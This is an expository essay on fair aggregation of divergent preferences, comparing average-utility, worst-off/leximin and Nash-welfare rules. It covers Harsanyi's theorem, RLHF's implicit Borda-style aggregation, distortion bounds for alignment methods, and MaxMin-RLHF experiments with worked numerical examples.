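# Fair Aggregation of Divergent Preferences: Social Choice Rules, Proportional Representation and Per-User Nash Welfare

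## The problem, the data and a worked example

Preference aggregation turns many people's preferences into one decision that applies to all of them. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, took its modern form in the 1950s with work on voting. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists now apply the theory wherever people want different things and have to share the outcome.

Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* gives an example in which five people share an office and someone has to pick the background music from six programmes. Each programme pleases two or three of the five. No programme is best for everyone, because switching from any one to any other makes at least one person worse off.

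Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, raises the same problem. More than 1,500 municipalities have tried it (Aziz and Shah, *Participatory Budgeting*, 2020). In Poland alone, such votes allocated 627.5 million złoty in 2021 (*Participatory Budgeting*, 2023). Aziz and Shah imagine a town of 3,000 residents with 7 million dollars to spend. Projects A and B cost 3 million each, and C and D cost 2 million each. Two thousand residents like A and B equally and get nothing from the others, 500 care only about C, and 500 care only about D. The town can build A and B, which gives 2,000 people everything they want and 1,000 people nothing. Or it can build C, D and either A or B, which gives the 1,000 everything they want and the 2,000 half.

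A company that trains one AI model for all its users faces this choice too. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much such preferences differ by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four replies to each, most of them chosen to express different values. The responses were compared on two scales, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. The typical respondent was near the middle of both, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four combinations. The 21 language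 models that the researchers tested in English fell almost entirely into one combination, and their scores matched only 41% of the human ones.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods of training on human feedback treat such disagreement as measurement error. The methods assume that annotators (the people who judge a model's replies) are interchangeable, noisy observers of one shared truth. This works well on a question of fact, because more of the errors cancel as observers are added. It doesn't work for the grieving user. If 30 people in 100 really do want a religious reply, about 300 in 1,000 will want one too, so the disagreement remains however many people are asked.

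Recorded disagreement includes both legitimate differences and noise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements from two datasets by cause and found causes such as answer layout, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. More careful annotators would have "corrected" few of these disagreements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds ambiguous wording, which people can legitimately read in different ways. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people also click on answers when they have only a weak preference, or none at all. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defends variation between annotators as an expression of human values, but concedes that it is still hard to tell apart from mistakes in practice. So a 70/30 split in a dataset doesn't prove a 70/30 split in values. Better measurement can fix that part of the problem,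 but the remaining disagreement still needs an aggregation rule.

### Users, options and utilities

A *user* is a person whose preferences count, and an *option* is a possible outcome of the decision, such as a music programme, a set of projects or a reply. A *group* is a set of users with similar preferences or a shared label, such as the 2,000 residents who want A and B.

Some decisions can combine several options. For example, a manager can divide a shared radio's playing time among several stations. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) calls such an outcome a *mixture*, a term that also covers divisions of money and lotteries over options. It even calls picking a single outcome outright unfair on its face. Some problems don't allow such a division, though, because an option such as a town fountain must be built whole or not at all.

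A user's *utility* for an option is a number that measures how good the option is for them. For a mixture it is the expected value, so a user who gets 1 from the jazz station and 0 from everything else has utility 0.3 when jazz plays 30% of the time. What the number measures depends on the problem. When a town decides where to put a post office, Moulin uses the distance from each resident's home, which anyone can check with a map. But he doubts that a common scale exists for people's taste for a piece of cake.

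### What people can report

A decision rule works from what people report. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists many possible formats for these reports, including free text. Most of the theory uses rankings, approvals or utilities.

A ranking puts the options in order and contains nothing about the size of the gaps. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, show how much that can matter. Take 100 voters, of whom 50 prefer a to b and 50 prefer b to a. The rankings give no reason to choose either, so say that a wins. Now suppose that a's supporters hardly care, with utility of about 0.5 for both options, while b's supporters get 1 from b and 0 from a. Then a delivers a total of 25 and b would have delivered 75. The worst such ratio, over all the utilities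 that fit the rankings, is the *distortion* of a voting rule, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) traces the loss to exactly this missing information about intensity. (Rules that use rankings alone also run into Arrow's theorem, which shows that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter is a dictator.)

Approvals are simpler still, since each user just marks the options they like. They don't record any order among the approved options or among the rest. They also don't show how much a user had to like an option to approve it, so one person may approve only options they love while another approves any they could tolerate. According to *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), the vast majority of real city-budget votes let each voter approve up to a fixed number of projects, though this choice has little formal justification. In the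 paper's comparison of several ballot formats, voters learned this format fastest and thought it the easiest to use.

Reported utilities would fill both gaps, if people could supply them. Anshelevich and colleagues note that users may not know their own utilities, and that working them out is mentally demanding. Even honest, careful reports don't guarantee that my 0.6 and your 0.6 stand for the same amount of benefit, as a rule that adds utilities requires.

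### Pairwise comparisons and RLHF

The data behind AI models usually comes as *pairwise comparisons*. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. (When annotators rank four replies instead, developers often break the ranking up into its six pairs.) To get from these clicks to numbers, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that people choose with some randomness and that the chance of preferring one option to another depends on the difference in utility:

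P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

If the first option is better by 1, the user picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 1/1.368, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, users pick the worse option less often when their preference is strong than when it is mild, so comparisons contain information about intensity if there are enough of them.

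Two features of the formula cause trouble for aggregation. The first is that only differences between utilities matter, so utilities of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as utilities of 102 and 101. This is harmless for forecasting clicks, but Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) multiply utilities together in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They observe that adding a constant to the utilities can change which outcome their rule selects, even though the constant cancels from every comparison.

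The other problem arises when developers pool data from many users. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose reply X over reply Y. The best-fitting utility difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Neither this estimate nor the pooled counts can show whether 70 annotators firmly prefer X and 30 firmly prefer Y, or whether all 100 mildly prefer X and each had a 30% chance of choosing Y.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the training method that made this model of choice widespread. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that scores replies, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly, normally with a penalty for moving too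 far from the starting model. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs, which may be random and therefore a mixture. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert writes that it is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. People probably also differ most on these matters.

Comparisons are also limited because annotators can only judge the replies they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from each model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned traditional. Asking the models for four replies with diverse values raised that average to 60%.

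Zhong and colleagues give an example of the harm that pooling users' comparisons can do. Half the users get 1 from option A, 0.5 from B and 0 from C, and the other half get 0, 0.5 and 1. The three options look alike in the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model can't single out B, the compromise, and a tie-break may land on A or C and leave half the users with nothing. Developers who keep the two groups' comparisons separate can learn each group's utilities and see that B gives everyone 0.5. But average utility is also 0.5 for all three options, so they have a reason to pick B only if their rule gives some weight to how utility is distributed.

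### A family of rules

One formula covers the main rules that work on utilities. For utilities u₁ to uₙ of n users, the *power mean* is

W_a = (mean of uᵢ^a)^(1/a)

and the rule is to choose whatever makes W_a highest. The parameter a sets how much low utilities weigh. At a = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which gives the average utility (utilitarian) rule. As a goes to minus infinity, W_a approaches the lowest utility in the population, which gives the worst-off (egalitarian) rule. At a = 0 the expression itself breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all utilities. Ranking outcomes by the geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the product, or by the sum of the logarithms, and this is *per-user Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash.

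*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with two users and the utility vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) to show how the average and worst-off rules disagree. The table adds Nash welfare and a less extreme pair.

| Utilities | a = 1 (average) | a = 0 (Nash) | a → −∞ (worst-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | 1 |
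| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average ranks (3, 0) above (1, 1), and the order flips once a drops below about 0.63. The average and Nash welfare both rank (5, 1) above (2, 2), and that order flips only once a drops below about −0.35. Nash welfare therefore differs from protecting the worst-off, because it allows some inequality in return for a large enough gain. But it never ranks an outcome that leaves someone with zero utility above one that leaves everybody with more than zero.

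Moulin derives this family from a few conditions, for utilities above zero. The ranking of outcomes should be continuous and treat all users alike. Users who are equally well off under two outcomes should have no influence on the choice between them, which forces the rule to be a sum of some function of each user's utility. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should not change the ranking, which leaves only powers and the logarithm as possible functions. Last, moving utility from a better-off user to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged and the gap reduced, should never count as a loss. This rules out values of a above 1. With a = 2, for instance, taking everything from one user and giving it to another would count as an improvement.

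A reader can reject any of these conditions. For example, the condition about uninvolved users rules out the view that how much one user should get depends on how well third parties are doing.

### Seventy and thirty

A single example makes it easier to compare the rules. There are 100 users, 70 in a majority and 30 in a minority, and three options:

| Option | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
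| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose X is the secular reply to the grieving user, Y is the religious one, and M is a reply with a little of both that is nobody's first choice. Majority users rank the options X, M, Y, and minority users rank them Y, M, X. These rankings would be the same if M were worth 0.1 to each user instead of 0.6. On an approval ballot, M's support depends on whether 0.6 exceeds each user's private threshold for approval.

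A system can also mix X, Y and M. If it uses them for shares x, y and m of the time, each majority user gets x + 0.6m and each minority user gets y + 0.6m. An even split between X and Y gives all 100 users 0.5, which is worse than the 0.6 they get from M. No mixture of X and Y alone can give both groups 0.6, because the two groups' utilities add up to only 1.

The zeros are also an assumption. In this example, a user gets 0 from the option made for the other group, and the Nash answer in particular depends on putting the zero there.

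## Maximise average utility

The average utility rule chooses whatever gives users the highest mean utility. In the 70/30 example, X has an average of 0.70, M has 0.60 and Y has 0.30. No mixture can beat X, because a mixture's average lies between the averages of its options. The majority therefore gets its favourite reply every time, and each minority user gets a utility of 0.

Utilitarians would answer that this rule counts the minority in full. If the choice switched from X to M, each minority user would gain 0.6, or 18 units in total, and each majority user would lose 0.4, or 28 in total. Anyone who switches anyway values a unit of benefit less when it goes to a majority user. Counting every unit equally can also favour a minority that has more at stake. If Y were worth 3 to each minority user instead of 1, its average would be 0.90 and it would win, although 70 of the 100 users would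 still vote for X.

Jeremy Bentham told his readers to "Sum up the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency", but he gave no argument for summing. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that John Stuart Mill also gave little argument for it, even though there are alternatives, such as giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for summing.

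### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is about choices between lotteries. It has three premises:

- Each user ranks lotteries by expected utility, which requires preferences that meet the consistency axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
- The social ranking, which orders lotteries from better to worse overall, meets the same axioms.
- If every user finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the social ranking. If at least one of them also finds A strictly better, the social ranking puts A strictly higher.

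The social ranking therefore orders lotteries by a weighted sum of users' utilities, with positive weights. If the ranking also treats all users alike, the weights are equal. For a fixed population, ranking by the sum is the same as ranking by the average.

To see why, suppose a fair coin toss decides between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two users. Each user's expected utility is 0.5, the same as they would get from (0.5, 0.5) for certain. Both users are indifferent between the toss and (0.5, 0.5), so by the third premise the two options are equal in the social ranking. By the second premise, the social value of the toss is the average of the social values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equal if the social ranking treats the users alike. So (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are all equally good.

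The general proof works the same way. The third premise makes the social value of a lottery depend only on the users' expected utilities. Since individual utilities and social value are both calculated as expectations, the value of a 50–50 lottery must lie exactly halfway between the values of its two outcomes, and similarly for other odds. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, has this property. The weights are positive because a gain for one user that leaves nobody else worse off must count as an improvement.

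Anyone who thinks (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0) has to give up a premise. A rule that scores each final outcome by its lowest utility ranks a certain (0.45, 0.45) above the coin toss, since either result of the toss leaves somebody with 0. But both users prefer the toss, so this rule breaks the third premise. Applying the rule to expected utilities avoids that problem, because the toss then scores 0.5, but it breaks the second premise, under which a lottery over two outcomes that each score 0 should also score 0. Nash welfare, applied to users' expected utilities, breaks the second premise in the same way.

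Harsanyi had offered another argument in 1953. In it, an observer must choose for the 100 users without knowing which one they will be, with an equal chance of being each. X gives the observer a 70% chance of a utility of 1 and M gives a certain 0.6, so an observer who maximises expected utility picks X. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, list several weak points in this argument. Not knowing who you will be doesn't obviously justify equal probabilities. The observer's attitude to risk is itself a personal preference, and different observers could have different ones. An observer who sets aside all of their own preferences may also no longer be anyone in particular.

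### Objections from Diamond and Sen

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose there is one indivisible good, and it would be equally good for Ann or Bob to have it. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) traces a line of criticism to this objection, which Amartya Sen took further in 1970.

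Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the axioms, listing the sure-thing principle among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". According to this principle, if one choice is at least as good as another however some event turns out, it is at least as good overall. Once the coin has landed, either Ann or Bob has the good, and both results are as good as giving it to Ann, so by this principle the toss can't have added anything. The disagreement is about whether having had a chance is itself worth something to Bob. If it is, a defender of the axioms can include it in the description of the outcome, but then "Bob lost a fair toss" and "nobody considered Bob" are different outcomes, and the axioms no longer show that the toss is pointless.

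Sen's best-known objection is that the utilities the theorem adds up may not measure how much people benefit. Suppose a user is indifferent between getting M for certain and a 60% chance of their favourite reply. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, M is worth 0.6 to them. M might give them 60% of the benefit, or it might give them only 36% and they dislike risk, so that their utility is the square root of the benefit. If everyone is like that, the theorem leads to a sum of square roots, which gives extra weight to people with less, whereas utilitarians wanted to add up the benefits themselves.

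Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "benefit" had no precise scale until decision theory supplied one. Earlier utilitarians spoke of well-being without settling how to quantify it, so on Greaves's account Harsanyi made their claim precise rather than replacing it with a different one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the utilitarian sum, then add assumptions under which Harsanyi's conclusion has a utilitarian meaning. They consider his argument incomplete but not flawed, and they don't offer their result as an independent reason to be a utilitarian.

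The theorem also doesn't set the relative weights of different users' utilities. A person's choices between lotteries stay the same if all their utilities double, so those choices can't determine how much one user's unit of utility should count against another's. Weighting users equally requires a common scale, which has to come from something other than these choices.

Mongin and Pivato put more emphasis on the theorem's failure when people disagree about probabilities. Two residents may both support a new road, one because she is sure it will bring in shops and the other because he is sure it will keep them out. The third premise requires the social ranking to respect their agreement, even though at least one of them is wrong. Greaves reports a similar complaint, that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference as their tastes.

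I find the theorem most useful for showing that anyone who rejects the average must also reject one of the theorem's premises or dispute the scale.

### What RLHF computes instead

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons, as RLHF does, can rank two replies in the opposite order from their average utility. Suppose an existing reply is worth 0 to everyone, and a new one is worth 1 to 70% of users and −10 to the other 30%. The new reply's average utility is −2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 70% pick it 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so it wins 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. The comparisons would hardly change if the new reply were worth −100 to the 30%, because those users already almost never pick it.

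RLHF gives the least weight to users with the strongest preferences because of the shape of the logistic curve. When a user already picks one reply nearly every time, a stronger preference barely changes their choices. For normally distributed data and utilities that are linear in a reply's features, Aouad and colleagues prove that RLHF learns a weighted average of users' utilities, in which each user's weight is the typical variance of their choices. On a single comparison, this variance is 0.25 for a user who is indifferent, about 0.20 for a utility difference of 1, and about 0.05 for a difference of 3.

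The reward also depends on which replies the developer compared. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work to show that training on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, the chance that a random user prefers the reply to a random alternative from the dataset. The result covers both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

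The 70/30 example shows how this can matter. If M's value is raised to 0.9 for everyone, M has the highest average. If users' choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model with all utilities multiplied by 10, X beats M in 51% of comparisons, because the majority slightly prefers it. But M beats Y in 78% of comparisons, while X beats Y in only 70%. RLHF therefore ranks M first if Y makes up more than about 13% of the sampled replies and X first if Y makes up less, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

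Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using utilities they estimated for political groups. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. They also give an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, but pooled training favours medium because it has the highest Borda count.

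### Why the average is still a natural target

Even if a developer knew exactly how often each type of user prefers each reply, each type's utilities would be known only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues therefore ask which objectives rank replies the same way whatever constants are added. They prove that, given enough possible replies and a mild condition such as continuity, only affine functions of the types' utilities (weighted sums plus a constant) do so.

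Adding 1 to each minority user's utilities in the original example changes the averages to 1.0 for X, 0.9 for M and 0.6 for Y, which leaves their order unchanged. But the worst-off rule switches from M to X, because X now gives everyone 1 while M leaves the majority at 0.6. The rule that maximises the product of all users' utilities makes the same switch.

This result concerns what can be learned from comparisons and is not a moral argument against the other rules. A developer who can fix each user's zero point in some other way can use those rules. The result also allows unequal weights. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more. They call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

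Averaging also assumes that different people's utilities are on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. If one annotator is merely more careful than another, the model will assign the careful one larger differences in utility, and the average will give that person more influence.

### Recovering the average

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a population that illustrates this. With utilities again multiplied by 10, about 48 of 1,000 users get 1 from option a and 0 from every other option. The other 952 get 0 from a and 0.01 from every other option. At these group sizes, every pair of options splits 50–50. Option a has about five times the average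 utility of any other, but a method that sees one comparison per user can only guess which option it is.

Progress therefore depends on an extra assumption or extra data. The Sign Estimator of Aouad and colleagues assumes that users' utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average. It looks for a reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, and ignores how lopsided the vote on each pair was. Under symmetry, the reply with the higher average utility also wins more than half of the comparisons, so the method recovers the right order. Without symmetry it can fail. In the example with values of 1 and −10, the new reply wins 51% of comparisons, so the Sign Estimator would choose it, as RLHF does.

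Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to another, across 43,834 pairs. RLHF's ranking disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of pairs, and the Sign Estimator's on 8.2%. The angle between the learned and true utility vectors was 63° for RLHF and 41° for the Sign Estimator. It is encouraging that the Sign Estimator did better even though these utilities didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, but simulated people may differ from one another less than real people do. When the researchers made the variance of users' utilities 12 times as large, disagreement rose to 18.2% for RLHF and 11.2% for the Sign Estimator.

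The other approach is to record who made each comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two comparisons by the same person is enough to estimate how much users differ, and so to partly correct DPO. If every user type labels every pair, a developer can train a policy directly to maximise average utility. But with more than three types, any such training method that is guaranteed to reach the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards avoids discarding this data, but requires training and storing more models.

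### How far from the average a method can fall

Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to training methods. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Earlier work on voting assumed that people rank options without error, but Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's choices are random and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by a parameter β, so a higher β means more consistent choices. The bounds on distortion hold for any population as the number of comparisons grows without limit. They concern only the population's average, so in the original example a method with a perfect distortion of 1 would choose X and leave the minority with 0. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for subgroups.

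When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The logistic curve explains this number. At β = 10, a small difference in utility shifts the choice probability at a rate of 2.5 per unit, while a full difference of 1 shifts it by only 0.5. Many weak preferences can therefore cancel a few strong ones that are worth five times as much, as they did in the population of 1,000.

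Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which trains a policy that no rival policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves this bound exactly. RLHF with no limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model has distortion of at most the square of the bound, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of picking an option that is better by 1 | Nash Learning from Human Feedback | RLHF with no limit (at most) |
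|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

In practice developers limit that movement, and then RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three replies, a, b and c. Nearly all users get utility 1 from c, 1/β from a and 0 from b, while a tiny minority gets 1 from b and 0 from the others. Suppose β = 10 and the minority is 1 user in 1,000. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does, because of the minority. If almost all the comparisons involve c, this small edge gives b a higher reward than a. The edge does harm only if the policy can't switch to c. If the starting model almost never produces c and the limit keeps it that way, RLHF chooses b over a and delivers about a hundredth of the average utility that a would.

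With these numbers, the example works only if c makes up more than 99.8% of the replies in the comparisons but is almost absent from the starting model's output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when replies are distributed the same way in the comparisons and in the starting model's output. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions. For a representative range of limits on how far the policy can move, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If no reply is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 4.6. If the frequencies match, distortion is proportional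 to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers who want a high average can therefore avoid the worst case by collecting comparisons between replies from the model they are about to train.

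## Protect the worst-off

The worst-off rule ranks outcomes by their lowest utility. In the 70/30 example, that is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.6 for M, so M wins and everyone gets 0.6, whereas X won under the average rule. No mixture improves on this, because the two groups' utilities add up to at most 1.2 and raising one group above 0.6 pushes the other below it.

The moral idea is that nobody should bear a loss so that people who are already better off can gain. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows how the average rule allows such losses in AI training. Suppose a change to a policy lowers utility by 1 for a small group of the worst-off users and raises it by 1 for everyone else. If the group is 10% of users, the average rises by 0.8. The average rises whenever the group is less than half of users, while the lowest utility falls by 1 however small the group is.

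### Rawls and Sen

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) asks which principles free and rational people would agree to as equals, without knowing who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi's observer, who assumes an equal chance of being each person, picks the highest average utility. Rawls thought the people he described would reject that choice, because nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss just to make the total larger. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) finds it very unclear what they would choose. Sen was more impressed by Rawls's direct objections to what utilitarianism does to liberty and equality.

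Rawls's own principle is narrower than the worst-off rule. It applies to the basic structure of society, and Rawls measured how well off people are by an index of primary goods, not by utilities. Primary goods are things he presumed every rational person wants, such as rights, opportunities and income. No economic gain can justify giving up basic liberties, and social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Applying the rule to utilities, or to choices such as office music or a chatbot's replies, therefore needs an argument that Rawls didn't supply.

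Sen's example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. Suppose they have 100 units of income to divide and, for illustration, the other person's utility is the square root of their income. Total utility is highest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other person gets 80, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less utility from any given amount. Equalising utilities, as the worst-off rule does here, reverses the split to 80 and 20. Rawls's principle depends only on income, so each person gets 50.

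Sen thought that ignoring the disability was too harsh. But he also saw the appeal of ignoring utility, because a rule that equalises utility must give extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with a sandwich and beer. He proposed looking instead at people's basic capabilities, meaning what they are able to do.

### Max-min and leximin

*Max-min* means maximising the lowest utility. It often leaves ties, which *leximin* breaks by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. Shenoy and Martin point to a version of this in Rawls's book that compares representative members of society instead of individuals.

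Aziz and colleagues give a procedure for finding the leximin mixture. To see how it works, imagine four colleagues who share a radio. Ana likes jazz and rock, Ben likes only news, Carla likes jazz and news, and Dev likes rock and news. Each person's utility is the share of the time that the radio plays something they like. The average rule would play news all day, which pleases three of them and gives Ana 0. Leximin proceeds as follows:

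1. Find the highest utility that everyone can have at once. Ana and Ben have no station in common, so their utilities add up to 1 and the answer is 0.5. News must therefore play exactly half the time.
2. Fix the utilities of the people who can't rise above that level without someone else falling below it. These are Ana and Ben.
3. Using only the mixtures that remain, raise the lowest utility among the others. Carla gets 0.5 from the news plus the share for jazz, and Dev gets 0.5 plus the share for rock. Dividing the other half of the day equally gives them 0.75 each.

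With more people, the last two steps repeat until everyone's utility is fixed. Max-min alone would also have allowed jazz for the entire other half, which gives Carla 1 and leaves Dev at 0.5.

Sen derives leximin from a strong preference for equality. His first premise is that, for utility levels a > b > c > d, giving two people b and c is at least as good as giving them a and d, because the gap between them is smaller. The second, due to Patrick Suppes, is that one outcome is better than another if its utilities are at least as high, position by position, and at least one is higher, no matter who holds which position. Sen also requires the rule to rank all possible outcomes, and to rank any two based only on the utilities in those two. Together these conditions imply leximin.

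### How much and how many

The first premise is also the easiest to attack. It ranks (3, 2) above (4, 1), which many people would accept, but it also ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1), because the size of the gains and losses makes no difference. In the 70/30 example, suppose M were worth only 0.1 to everyone and only one option could be chosen. Leximin would still choose M over X, so 70 people would lose 0.9 each in order for 30 people to gain 0.1 each.

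The number of people on each side makes no difference either. Sen considered a milder rule that gives a worse-off person priority over one better-off person, but not necessarily over two or more. He reports a proof that, under the same conditions on ranking outcomes, this milder rule implies full leximin. This can happen because comparisons can be chained. If three people have utilities of (1, 10, 10), the milder rule ranks (2, 4, 10) higher, since only the first two people are affected and the lower of their utilities rises. By the same reasoning, (3, 4, 4) is better still. The first person's gain of 2 therefore outweighs a loss of 6 for each of the other two, and longer chains would let it outweigh losses for a million people.

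Aziz and colleagues describe the same problem as *clone invariance*, which means that adding a user with the same preferences as an existing user changes nothing. If 50 more people who like only news joined the office, news would still play half the time. If the split between majority and minority were 99 to 1 instead of 70 to 30, leximin would still choose M, although the average would be 0.60 instead of 0.99. Without M, leximin would divide the time equally between X and Y, so a single user would control as much of it as the other 99 combined. Clone invariance also gives people less reason to vote, because anyone who knows a like-minded person is voting can stay home without affecting the result.

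Aziz and colleagues think this is acceptable when the aim is a guarantee for each individual. Their example is a club that must offer important training to its members. Someone who can attend only on Tuesdays needs the training as much as any of the 40 people who can attend only on Thursdays, and the larger group's size doesn't make a second Thursday session more urgent than the first Tuesday one. They say numbers should definitely matter for public budgets and broadcasting, where they prefer guarantees that grow with the size of a group.

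By that test, a chatbot's tone is closer to broadcasting, while its ability to understand a user's dialect may be closer to the training. I think the rule is much easier to defend for a minimum that everyone needs than for matters of taste.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the worst-off rule into a training method for language models. It starts from a proof that a single reward model must fall short for some groups, and that the shortfall grows as a group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. First, the developer takes several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its own annotators, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training, the developer finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to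 raise that group's reward, while keeping the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The method takes the lowest utility over groups, not users. This makes no difference if everyone in a group has the same preferences, because of clone invariance.

The larger of the two experiments used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and annotators simulated by GPT-4. After four rounds, the first stage had put every simulated user in the right group. The table gives results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often a single reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

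| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The single reward model clearly failed the minority, predicting its choices less accurately than a coin toss once one group outnumbered the other by two to one. The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. The users in its clustering experiment were evenly split, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where its advantage for the second group is eight points, or about four of the 50 test prompts. The even split also means the experiment didn't test how the method performs when the worst-off group is small.

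### When the worst-off group is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly. They repeated a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which a model continues film reviews for a majority that wants positive ones and a minority that wants short ones. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' scores came close to parity only once the minority reached roughly 20%.

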